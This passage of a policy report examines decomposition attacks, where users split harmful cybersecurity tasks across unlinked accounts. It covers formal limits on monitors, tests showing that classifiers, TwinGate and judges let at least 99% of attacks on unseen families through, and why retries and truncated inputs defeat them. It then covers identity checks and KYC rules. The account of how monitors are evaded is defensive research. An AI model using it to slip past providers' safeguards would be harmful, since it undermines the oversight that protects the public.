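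The same reasoning works for a whole set of tasks. Let D be the sum of the smallest numbers, one for each task (4 in the example above). Let B be the average number of matched controls that the defender is willing to block during one attack campaign. Stopping every task with probability x costs at least D × x blocked controls, so x can't be larger than B/D. The lowest attack success rate that any defender can guarantee across all the tasks is therefore:

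attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

The maximum keeps the rate from falling below zero when B is larger than D. The formula assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each operation and that tasks don't share operations.

A defender can reach this limit with a single weighted coin flip. With probability B/D, it blocks the chosen operation of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing. A separate flip for each task would protect each one equally well, but an attacker who tried every task would be more likely to complete at least one.

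Sun and colleagues apply the formula to 91 tasks with 365 operations in total. If each operation has one matched control, the smallest number for every task is 1, so D is 91. The provider must then block 91 of the 365 controls, or 24.93%, to stop every attack. If it is willing to block only 1% of the controls, B is 3.65 and the attacker still succeeds 96% of the time.

The researchers' dataset has 11,393 matched controls, with between 10 and 53 for each operation. Even if the defender blocked as few controls as possible, stopping every attack would block 1,998 of them, or 17.54%. Stopping a quarter of the tasks would block only 2.23%, because the defender could choose the tasks that require blocking the fewest controls.

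The share of harmless users a provider must turn away therefore depends heavily on each task's least popular operation. If no harmless user wants one of the operations, the provider can block it and stop the attack without turning anyone away. If several tasks need the same operation, blocking it can stop all of them. When the researchers assumed that tasks shared 80% of their operations, stopping every attack meant turning away 13.41% of the controls, down from 17.54%.

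### Familiar customers and new ones

These costs assume that the provider can't use a group's history to tell the attacker from harmless users, but sometimes it can. Suppose all the harmless requests for an operation come from one group, which the provider soon recognises, while the attacker always uses a new group. The provider can then block each new group's first request for that operation and allow later ones.

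Each harmless group then loses only its first request. With one such group for each of the 91 tasks, the provider blocks 91 of the 11,393 controls, or about 0.80%. This stops every attacker who makes only one attempt.

If every harmless request also comes from a new group, the same rule blocks everyone who asks for the chosen operations, and the loss to harmless users rises back to 17.54%. The requests and tasks are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the provider sees harmless users.

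Most services probably fall somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues simulated many ways of randomly assigning harmless requests to groups, with the provider blocking 1% of the controls. The median attack success rate was 80%, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 36% and 91%. They had no data on which of these arrangements resembles a real service. Detection might be easier for a company that sells mainly to long-standing business customers than for a free chatbot with many new visitors.

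### What happens when the attacker tries again

Harmless users also try again when a provider refuses their requests. To stop an attacker who can make R attempts, the provider has to block all R. Since it can't tell the attacker from harmless users, it has to block all of the harmless users' attempts too.

Let d be the share of harmless users whom the defender would turn away if it always enforced its cheapest blocking rule. Let β be the share of harmless requests that it blocks, including retries. If it enforces the rule with probability x, each harmless user produces on average Rdx blocked requests and 1 + (R − 1)dx requests in total. Dividing the first by the second gives β. Solving for x then gives the lowest possible attack success rate:

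attack success rate = max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β]))

With R = 1, this becomes 1 − β/d, which is the one-attempt formula written with shares of requests instead of counts. The table uses d = 0.0506, which lies between the easy and hard cases above, and assumes the defender can block 1% of harmless requests.

| Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Harmless users refused every time |
|---|---|---|
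| 1 | 80.2% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 0.13% |
| 16 | 98.8% | 0.06% |

The last column explains much of the increase. Each harmless user who keeps trying uses up more of the defender's 1% allowance, so the defender can enforce its rule less often. If the defender instead limits the share of *users* it turns away to 1%, the attack success rate stays at about 80% however many attempts the attacker makes. The claim that retries defeat even an ideal defender therefore depends on applying the 1% limit to blocked requests instead of blocked users.

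Counting requests instead of users makes a large difference when the defender wants to stop every attack. With d = 0.0506, the defender would have to turn away 5.06% of harmless users, whether those users made one attempt each or sixteen. Their requests would be 5.06% of all harmless requests if they made one attempt each, but 46% if they made sixteen.

Real monitors may also block one version of a request and allow another. If a monitor blocked 90% of the requests for an operation, and its decisions were independent, someone who tried sixteen times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one request through.

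Sun and colleagues also simulated an attacker that learned only from whether its requests got through. Across 3,072 simulated cases, its median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that didn't adapt. The defender can't learn this way, because blocking a request doesn't show whether it came from an attacker or a harmless user. But the simulated monitor stayed the same between attempts, so the attacker may have had an easier task than it would against a detector like TwinGate, which stores failed attempts.

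### Testing ten policies

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues began with 500 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks and used nine for development. Two commercial models refused all the remaining 491 when asked directly. The researchers kept a task only if an unguarded local model failed to complete it alone but succeeded after splitting it and combining the guarded model's answers. This left 262 tasks, 91 of which had at least ten matched controls for every operation.

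The attack therefore failed on 229 of the 491 tasks (47%) even without a monitor. The success rates below cover only tasks on which the researchers already knew splitting worked, so the rates measure how well a monitor stops a working attack, not how often an attacker would succeed overall.

Language models wrote the matched controls as harmless requests for the same operations in different settings, languages and styles. The researchers kept a control only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's fragment. They also used 1.5 million unrelated requests as background traffic.

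The researchers compared ten policies, including having no defence. A policy counted as usable only if it blocked no more than 1% of the matched controls and no more than 0.5% of the background traffic. They set the thresholds on separate tasks and then ran two tests. The first used tasks built in much the same way as the training tasks, and the second used 11 families of related tasks that were new to the defences. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt.

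| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Controls blocked | Attack success, unseen families | Controls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Version of the online monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
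| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with a ledger of what requests supply | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known operations | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of operations | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

In the first test, the judge with a running summary was the only usable policy that stopped any attacks, and it reduced the success rate by 2.4 points. On the unseen families, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time against every usable policy. In another test, with the largest number of matched controls, a second attempt raised the success rate to 100%.

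The running summary's 2.5% looks impressive, but the monitor also blocked nearly two thirds of the matched controls. Its threshold was supposed to keep this below 1% and didn't carry over to the new tasks. To find out whether poor thresholds explained all the failures, the researchers chose new ones using the results on the unseen families, which a provider couldn't do in practice. The best policy within the 1% limit still let 96% of attacks succeed. Allowing it to block 10% of the controls reduced this to 60%, and stopping every attack required blocking 65%. Bad thresholds therefore explain only part of the problem. (This check didn't include TwinGate or the online monitor.)

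Perfect knowledge of what each request supplied didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers kept one ledger for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched controls, because requests from unrelated users kept adding up to a complete task. Separate ledgers for each linkable group blocked no controls but also stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new group for each operation.

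Monitors did better when fewer harmless users wanted the same operations. With one matched control for each attack request on the unseen families, the attacker succeeded on a single attempt 40% of the time against the running summary and 65% of the time against the ledger with a judge. After five attempts, these figures rose to 84% and 100%. The formulas don't predict that fewer controls would help the monitors, since multiplying every number of controls by the same factor doesn't change the percentage of controls affected. The real monitors probably did better because fewer harmless requests looked like part of an attack.

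Another result shows that testing only one attempt can be misleading. In a preliminary check on the first set of tasks, matching requests to known operations stopped every attack while blocking less than 1% of the controls in most versions of the test. After one retry, attackers succeeded about 99% of the time in those versions.

### Is a fifth of the matched controls too many?

A monitor can block a large share of matched controls while blocking few harmless requests overall. In one version of the simulated traffic, only 0.061% of harmless requests were matched controls. There, a monitor with perfect knowledge of operations would stop every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.016% of all harmless requests, or one in 6,500. That is a lower false positive rate than TwinGate reported in its test.

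Sun and colleagues prefer to count matched controls separately because adding unrelated traffic makes any monitor look less disruptive without making it better at detecting attacks. That's a good reason for researchers to do so when comparing monitors, but a provider may reasonably care about the total as well, especially if the harm it wants to prevent is severe. Refusing a fifth of a small group's specialist requests might be acceptable for work related to biological weapons but not for ordinary software security.

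The provider would turn away fewer specialists if it could verify some of them. The 0.061% figure depends on how the researchers built their traffic, so a real provider would need to measure its own share.

### Why two promising detectors failed

The online monitor and TwinGate did well in their own tests partly because those tests contained evidence that Sun's experiment removes. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps when fragments leave enough repeated, related evidence to cluster. The subject of the requests could also have helped reveal the attacks in their tests, because most of the harmless traffic was unrelated to security.

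TwinGate's test had no matched controls. Sun and colleagues, who introduced the detector, also describe removing near-duplicates across the whole dataset. This made sense for training, but it would have removed any harmless request worded almost exactly like a malicious fragment. In the later experiment, every fragment had harmless counterparts that supplied the same operation.

This also helps explain why retries hardly helped attackers in TwinGate's own test, where a related request was good evidence of an attack. Another request for an operation is much weaker evidence when harmless users also want it.

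The comparison was also unfavourable to both detectors for reasons unrelated to the theorems. The tested version of the online monitor used a judge with 2 billion parameters instead of GPT-4.1 mini, and the judge read at most 400 characters of each request. All matched controls opened with similar background text, and for 2,488 of the 2,491 controls in the first test, the judge's extract ended before the actual request began. After the researchers deleted the background text, the judge gave the same score to 2,529 of 2,533 requests. With these scores, no threshold could separate attacks from harmless requests, and the calibrated threshold blocked nothing.

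The original monitor reads an agent's conversation as well as the user's requests, so this version's failure is weak evidence about how the original would perform with a better judge.

TwinGate had a similar problem, because it read only the first 64 tokens of requests that were typically well over 1,000 tokens long. The researchers made a corrected version that read up to 512 tokens and ignored the shared background text. It could partly tell needed operations from ordinary traffic (AUC 0.78), but it did no better than chance at telling the attacker's original fragments from matched controls (AUC 0.50).

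The corrected version still had no usable threshold. Almost every request was so similar to an earlier one that TwinGate couldn't block some requests without blocking far too many. It might have done better if trained on long programming requests, since its training data was mostly general questions and instructions. But even with better training, it still couldn't identify who was going to combine the answers.

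### How far the results apply

How far the theorems apply in practice depends on how often their assumptions hold. The most important assumption is that the attacker's requests look no different from harmless ones, both in what they ask for and in who appears to send them. This seems plausible for the wording, since an attacker can phrase a request the same way as anyone else. It's less certain for accounts, which can leave traces through payments, timing or earlier activity.

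The experiment can't measure whether real attackers give themselves away, because its design assumes that they don't. The researchers repeatedly changed which of several matching requests counted as the attacker's, while keeping the text and everything else visible to the monitor the same. This is a good way to stop a monitor from succeeding by recognising the dataset's style.

There is also no public data on how often people combine answers from unlinked accounts. Public chat logs don't record it, and Sun and colleagues don't claim to estimate it. They also created the matched controls to fit the attacker's operations, so the dataset doesn't show how many real users would ask for the same things. If some operations in real attacks are rare among harmless users, providers could stop those attacks while blocking far fewer harmless users.

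All the tasks involve cybersecurity programming, where software tests can check whether an answer works. The results may not carry over to biology or chemistry, where the harmless uses are different and answers are harder to test. The test on unseen tasks also covered only 11 families, and most of the tasks in the other test came from the same broad groups as the training data.

The paper is a preprint and appears to have no published reply yet. Researchers could test its conclusions by running the original online monitor on the same matched controls, or by having a provider measure how many harmless customers request each operation. The second test would be especially useful because it could show whether the costs in the formulas are realistic.

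### Ways around the limit

Sun and colleagues name several defences to which the result does not apply, because they give the provider more information or change what the attacker can do. One is to link accounts reliably, and payment records, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials could all help with this. How well identity checks can link accounts is a separate question.

Making new identities and retries harder to get also helps, but limiting retries isn't enough. If harmless users also came from new groups and the provider blocked 1% of the 11,393 controls, an attacker with one attempt would still succeed about 94% of the time. New identities would have to be hard enough to get that attackers reused old ones, which would put more of a task in one history.

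Scoped authorisation gives customers access only to the capabilities their approved work requires. For example, a security company might get help testing its clients' systems, while an unknown customer gets only general advice. The provider could then refuse an operation to most people but allow it for approved customers with a legitimate use. Harmless users without approval would still lose access, and two approved customers could share their answers with each other.

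Providers can also control how people use the answers. If a model writes code that runs only in the provider's restricted environment, the provider can see what the code does and limit what leaves. This makes it harder to combine the pieces elsewhere. This approach suits agents that work with software better than questions about facts or methods, because anyone who reads an explanation can use it somewhere else.

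## What do identity checks stop?

A provider can get around the limit that Sun and colleagues proved by using better evidence of which accounts belong to the same person. Identity checks can supply some of that evidence, and they also make each new account more expensive. How much either effect helps depends on who has to pass a check and how many accounts an attacker needs.

### What each check establishes

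Companies use the word "verification" for several different tests.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number or payment card | Someone controlled the number or card at the time | Whether that person has others |
| Government document | Someone presented a document that the checker accepted | Whether it belongs to that person |
| Document and live selfie | The face at the camera matches the photo | Who uses the account afterwards |
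| Business registration | The organisation exists in official records | What each member of staff does |
| Hardware key | Whoever signs in holds a particular device | Who is holding it |
| One-per-person credential | The holder hasn't already registered with this service | Who the holder works with |

None of these checks shows what customers intend to do with the answers or whom they will share them with.

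A check can also confirm that a customer is a real person without showing whether that person is a new customer. Knowing whether the customer is new is more useful for linking accounts. A passport can establish both, but only if the checker compares it with the passports it has already seen.

### Who has to pass a check

OpenAI and Anthropic don't require most users to show an identity document. They ask for one when someone wants certain capabilities or when something about an account worries them.

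*OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reported that OpenAI was introducing document checks for organisations that wanted API access to its most advanced models. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's developer forum, contains a complaint that one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, however many the document's owner ran. The current rule appears stricter. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. Businesses may also have to provide registration documents and describe how they intend to use the service.

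This rule limits how many *verified* accounts a person can have. Anyone who fails or skips the check keeps their existing access, so a person whose fragments need only ordinary access never has to take it.

Anthropic introduced its identity checks in April 2026 for what it called a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported a related change to the privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July. A spokesperson said the change applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

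Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says an individual needs a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number. The page doesn't mention a limit of one account per person, or whether Anthropic checks if a document has already been used to verify another account. Without that check, Anthropic could confirm that several accounts each belong to a real person without noticing that they all belong to the same person.

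### Trusted access

Both companies run stricter programmes for cybersecurity, where professionals often need help that the companies refuse to give everyone.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main conditions | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, but not Astra |
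| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on Astra |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals on paid plans and organisations | Identity details, a description of the work and a promise to use set security controls | Less blocking of security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Stricter requirements than for Defense Access | A higher level of cyber access |
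| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | An in-depth review with the US government | The highest level of access |

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes an assessment that looks beyond documents to what an organisation does, whom it works for, and whether a government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

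These programmes also restrict where answers can go, which an identity check alone can't do. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling Daybreak or passing it on to outside users. Anthropic requires separate approval before a company uses its special access to do work for clients. In an approved managed service, the company's own staff operate the model, and clients never write prompts and receive only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. A dishonest company could break these rules, but it would risk losing access that took some effort to get.

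Approved customers also link their accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to one profile in Anthropic's verification portal. This lets Anthropic see when one organisation is using several access routes, which cloud platforms otherwise tend to hide. It helps only with customers who choose to apply, and an attacker who can get by with ordinary access has little reason to apply.

Trusted access can still help against attackers who never apply, because it lets the provider be stricter with everyone else. In the hardest arrangement Sun and colleagues studied, stopping every attack meant also blocking 17.54% of the harmless matched controls. If 80% of those harmless requests came from verified users whom the provider let through, the figure would fall to about 3.5%. This assumes verified users want the same mix of operations as other users, and that no attacker gets verified.

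### What new identities cost

Identity checks also protect a service by making it expensive to open many accounts. Suppose an attacker needs k identities, each attempt to get one through a check costs c, and the check rejects a share q of the attempts. If the attempts are independent, each success takes 1/(1 − q) attempts on average. The expected cost is:

cost = k × c / (1 − q)

The companies don't publish c or q, so the values here are invented. If an attempt costs $20 and the check rejects 80% of attempts, each accepted identity takes five attempts on average and costs $100. Five identities then cost $500, and 20,000 cost $2 million. In the table, each attempt still costs $20, but the share rejected varies.

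| Share rejected | Cost per accepted identity | Five identities | 20,000 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 | $200 | $800,000 |
| 80% | $100 | $500 | $2 million |
| 90% | $200 | $1,000 | $4 million |
| 99% | $2,000 | $10,000 | $40 million |

The cost doubles each time the share that gets through halves, so rejecting 99% instead of 98% doubles the cost, as does rejecting 90% instead of 80%.

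Identity checks add far more to the total cost of bulk extraction than to that of a task that needs only a few pieces. Even if a check stops 99% of attempts, five identities cost $10,000 in total, which an organised group could probably afford. The formula may understate the difference, because it assumes that the 20,000th identity is as easy to get as the first. If 80% of attempts are rejected, a bulk operation would make about 100,000 attempts and leave the checker with 80,000 rejections to study, compared with about 20 from someone who needs five identities.

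A higher total cost doesn't necessarily deter more, because it may be spread over many more answers. At $100 each, the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would have cost $2.4 million, or about 15 cents for each of their 16 million exchanges. Someone who sent one fragment of a task from each of five accounts would pay $500, or $100 per answer. An AI company might consider $2.4 million a reasonable price for that much training data, while a lone fraudster might not think a single task worth $500.

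### Getting less from each account

A provider can also raise an attacker's costs by limiting how many answers each account yields. An attacker who needs N answers and gets m from each account before losing it needs k = N/m accounts. Halving m raises the attacker's costs as much as doubling the price of an identity.

Anthropic's newest measures against distillation seem to work mainly in this way. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists controls on how Claude's reasoning data moves across accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The reasoning is the text Claude writes while working towards an answer, and copiers value it more than the answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence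 suggests that the new methods have cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and says its system's false positive rate is below 0.1%, though the article doesn't define that rate. Neither news report mentions identity checks.

If each account now yields a tenth to a hundredth of the data it did before, the attacker pays 10 to 100 times as much for the same amount. A provider that started by rejecting 80% of false identities would have to reject between 98% and 99.8% to achieve the same increase through identity checks alone. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure is an early estimate of its own success and covers the total harvested, not the yield per account. Still, it suggests that limits on use can do more against bulk copying than a somewhat better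 document check.

These limits would barely affect an attacker who needs five final answers. Ordinary customers send far more than five requests, so a usage cap has to allow for that, and the attacker doesn't need Claude's reasoning.

### Reuse, bans and names

The $500 bill assumes that the attacker buys five new identities for every task. If the accounts survive, the attacker can use them again. Suppose the provider bans each account with probability b after a task. An identity then lasts for 1/b tasks on average, and the average cost per task is:

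cost per task = k × c × b / (1 − q)

If the provider always bans the accounts, b is 1 and a task still costs $500. If it bans them a tenth of the time, the cost falls to $50. The provider is least likely to ban accounts whose requests look like those of harmless customers, so attackers spend the least on new identities when their requests are hardest to detect.

Reusing accounts has a drawback for the attacker, though. After ten tasks, each account holds ten fragments instead of one, which gives a stateful monitor more to analyze. If the provider links the five accounts and has kept the requests, it can also review all ten tasks.

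Bans matter more to someone with a long project, such as the rocket builders in Yemen, who could lose their accounts halfway through.

The formula also leaves out the risk of being identified. Someone might pay $100 for an account but refuse to attach their own name and face to it. Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, holds the document images and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it discloses verification data when the law requires it. Investigators who trace harm to an account may therefore be able to find out who verified it.

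Identity checks probably deter people who would have to use their own documents, even if they need only one account. They are less of a deterrent to people the relevant courts can't reach. Investigators also need a reason to look at an account, and a request that looks harmless doesn't give them one, even if it is a fragment of a harmful task. If the provider has deleted the requests before they start looking, they may have a name but no record of what that person asked.

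### Other people's identities

All this assumes that the identity belongs to whoever uses the account. It may instead be *stolen* (a real person's, used without their consent), *borrowed* (a real person's, used with their consent) or *synthetic* (an invented person's, although some of the details may be real).

Matching a live face with a document should help most against stolen identities, because the thief's face won't match the document. For synthetic identities, it matters more whether the checker can consult the document issuer's records. A borrowed identity is harder to stop because the person lending it can take the check with their own genuine document. Even a perfect check would accept them, and any later investigation would start with the lender.

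People replace identities after a ban, as the operator of the platform for virologists did, but the public record doesn't show how often document checks stop them. Anthropic didn't say whether the operator's new identities were stolen, borrowed or invented, or whether anyone had asked the operator for a document. Several of the large copying campaigns ran after Anthropic introduced its checks, but this is weak evidence that the checks fail because the company applied them in only a small number of cases.

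A provider would find it hard to measure q even for its own service. It can count the applications it rejects, but these include honest people with blurry photographs, and it doesn't know how many false identities it accepts. A rejection rate of 20% could come from a check that catches nearly every impostor or from one that mostly catches bad photographs. The provider could hire testers to try to pass with false identities, though the result would depend on how closely the testers resembled real attackers.

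Someone can also get into an account after its owner has passed every check, as the people with stolen Azure keys did. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, which stores a sign-in credential that nobody can copy to another device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as 1 September 2026, but OpenAI's page now gives 1 October. Anthropic is giving Defense Access customers until 15 December to adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys. Until then, their API keys expire every seven days. These measures make stolen access harder to use, though an owner can still lend someone the security key.

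### Honest people who fail

A stricter check usually rejects more honest people as well. In another invented example, one check wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants and a stricter one rejects 3%, so the stricter check turns away another 20,000 people per million honest applicants. If it also raises the share of false identities rejected from 80% to 90%, an attacker pays $1,000 for five identities instead of $500. With a trade-off like this, strict checks for everybody could be a poor way to stop small attacks.

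Some people fail identity checks because they lack an accepted document. OpenAI and Anthropic both require a physical document and refuse digital driving licences, student cards and photocopies. Many people have no passport, driving licence or national identity card, or have one that has expired. Others are excluded by where they live, because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

Checks can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the applicant. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individual users because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer blamed a failed check on a mismatch in the document's language and was told that the system didn't support a second attempt. OpenAI's current instructions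 allow retries in some cases, but its support staff still can't overturn a decision.

UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* relays complaints from people who said they lost their Claude accounts immediately after submitting Russian passports, although some lived in countries where Anthropic offers the service. Others reported passing the check with Russian driving licences. Nobody has confirmed the reports or explained the bans. If the passports were the reason, the check used nationality to infer where someone lives, which a passport doesn't show.

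The consequences of failing an identity check depend on what the check controls. A developer who fails OpenAI's organisation check keeps the access they had, but someone whose account Anthropic has flagged may have no way to clear themselves of suspicion except by passing the check.

The records from identity checks are themselves a risk. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* raises the concern that a verification company might go bankrupt and sell its biometric data, or lose it to hackers. People can't replace their face as they would a stolen password, and leaked documents and selfies could help criminals impersonate them. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or train models on them, but Persona still has a copy. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* includes privacy among its reasons for opposing broad legal duties to identify AI users.

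### Proving less

A service often doesn't need to know who someone is. To check that a user is an adult, for example, Anthropic works with Yoti, a company that can estimate age from a selfie or read it from a document. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked the age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail.

An age check that gives the same result for every adult protects privacy well but can't link accounts. One adult could pass it for any number of accounts, and Anthropic couldn't tell from the results that it was the same person each time.

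A *one-per-person credential* is meant to fill this gap. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a person once and signs a credential containing a secret number s, which the issuer itself never sees. When the person registers with a provider v, their device calculates a pseudonym:

P = F(s, v)

F always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can run it backwards to find s. The device also produces a mathematical proof that P comes from a validly signed credential, without revealing which one. If the person registers again with the same provider, P is the same, so the provider can refuse the second account or merge the two histories. Different providers receive different values of P, so they can't match them.

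A pseudonymous credential would provide most of the protection of a passport check against someone with three accounts at one provider, without revealing the person's name to the provider. It would also make bans last, because the provider could block the pseudonym and the person couldn't get a new one without another credential.

The credential wouldn't help when someone splits a task among three providers, because it is designed to prevent those providers from recognising the same customer. They could agree to use the same value for v, which would give each person one pseudonym everywhere. The providers could then compare records without exchanging names, but they could also follow a person's use of AI from one company to the next, and people would lose much of the privacy the credential was supposed to protect.

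These credentials also depend on the issuer. If it accepts a false identity, so does every provider that trusts it. If several issuers don't compare records, one person may get a credential from each. Issuers also have to replace lost credentials, and the owner gets a second pseudonym unless the replacement keeps the old secret or the issuer cancels the old credential. People can still borrow credentials, and lenders may feel safer because no name is attached.

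Lasting bans are also harder on people who are banned by mistake. At present, they may be able to start again with a new account, but with a one-per-person credential they would depend entirely on the appeal. The one-per-person limit could also be awkward for anyone who keeps separate work and personal accounts or runs several companies, unless the provider allowed a few linked accounts per person.

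## What would know-your-customer rules add?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which customers' identities to check and how strictly, and anyone who objects can try another provider. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would make these checks a legal duty. They could also require companies to find out who owns a business customer, keep records for years and report suspicious behaviour to the government.

Know-your-customer rules come from banking. An AI provider could copy most of what banks do to follow them, but it has no equivalent of the dollar amounts that some of the rules depend on.

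### What banks have to do

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the duties that US law places on banks. When a company wants an account, the bank must identify the company and then its *beneficial owners*, the people who really control it. One US definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it.

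Next, the bank assesses how risky the customer is and investigates high-risk customers more thoroughly. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it and reports suspicious activity to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, enforces these duties. Banks also keep identifying details for five years after an account closes, according to *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026).

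Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, even if it doesn't look suspicious or the bank has known the customer for decades. The Cato Institute explains that the report includes the name and address of the person making the transaction and the number of their identity document.

| Step | What an AI provider could do | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Check documents or business registration | Very little |
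| Find the real owner | Ask for the ownership details that the company gives its bank | The owner may not be the person who uses the answers |
| Assess risk | Consider the country, the line of work and the capabilities requested | Providers have few known cases to learn from |
| Monitor | Compare requests with the customer's stated purpose | A fragment may fit that purpose perfectly |
| Report large transactions | Nothing comparable | A prompt has no amount |
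| Report suspicious activity | Report accounts with a worrying pattern | A fragment may look the same as a harmless request |
| Keep records | Store identity details and requests | Some customers pay for zero data retention |

Splitting a task across accounts is harder to deal with than splitting a deposit, because requests have no amounts to add up. Someone who wants to deposit $18,000 without a report might make two deposits of $9,000, which is called *structuring*. A bank that knows both deposits come from the same person can add them together. A provider that links three accounts can read their requests together, but it then has to judge what someone could do with the combined answers.

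Structuring, or splitting deposits to avoid a report, is a federal crime in the United States, so prosecutors can act against the splitting itself. A similar offence for AI would be hard to write because programmers routinely divide their work into small requests, whereas there are few innocent reasons to split a deposit specifically to avoid a report.

Banking also shows that a duty may achieve little until someone enforces it. Egan and Heim write that US regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. Enforcement also needs staff, and the 2024 US budget gave FinCEN $229 million, including funding for 350 people.

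### Rules for sellers of computing power

Governments have done more to regulate companies that rent out computing power than to regulate those that sell access to a finished model. Know-your-customer rules are easier to apply to computing power because, like cash, it can be measured in amounts.

Egan and Heim proposed that US cloud companies check any customer whose project would use about as much computation as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the leading models. A cloud company could calculate that computation from the chip hours it bills, without looking at the customer's data. Only a handful of models would have crossed the threshold in 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so customers training models on that scale could presumably afford the cost of compliance.

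A customer above the threshold would name its directors and owners, describe its project and give details of anyone it sublet the computing power to. The cloud company would watch for use that didn't match the description. It would also report customers who fitted a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because the source of their funding was unclear.

Egan and Heim expected some customers to try structuring here too, by breaking a large training project into smaller ones, so they wanted cloud companies to look for one customer posing as several. But they left out *inference*, which means running a trained model. A decomposition attack on a provider's model uses only inference, so their scheme wouldn't detect one even if it worked perfectly.

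In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed its own rule. It would require US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The department could also restrict the access of people who used American servers for hacking. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal was partly a response to a 2021 executive order about malicious cyber activity.

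Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes another part of the proposal, which would require cloud companies to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The duty would apply when a company had "knowledge" of such a transaction, which included awareness of a high probability, so a company couldn't avoid the duty by deliberately not asking.

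The Department of Commerce doesn't seem to have finalised its know-your-customer rule for AI cloud services. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

The department did adopt a narrower rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It addresses a gap in US export controls. The controls stopped companies with headquarters in China from buying the most advanced AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips in other countries' data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. (BIS now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited this.)

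Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

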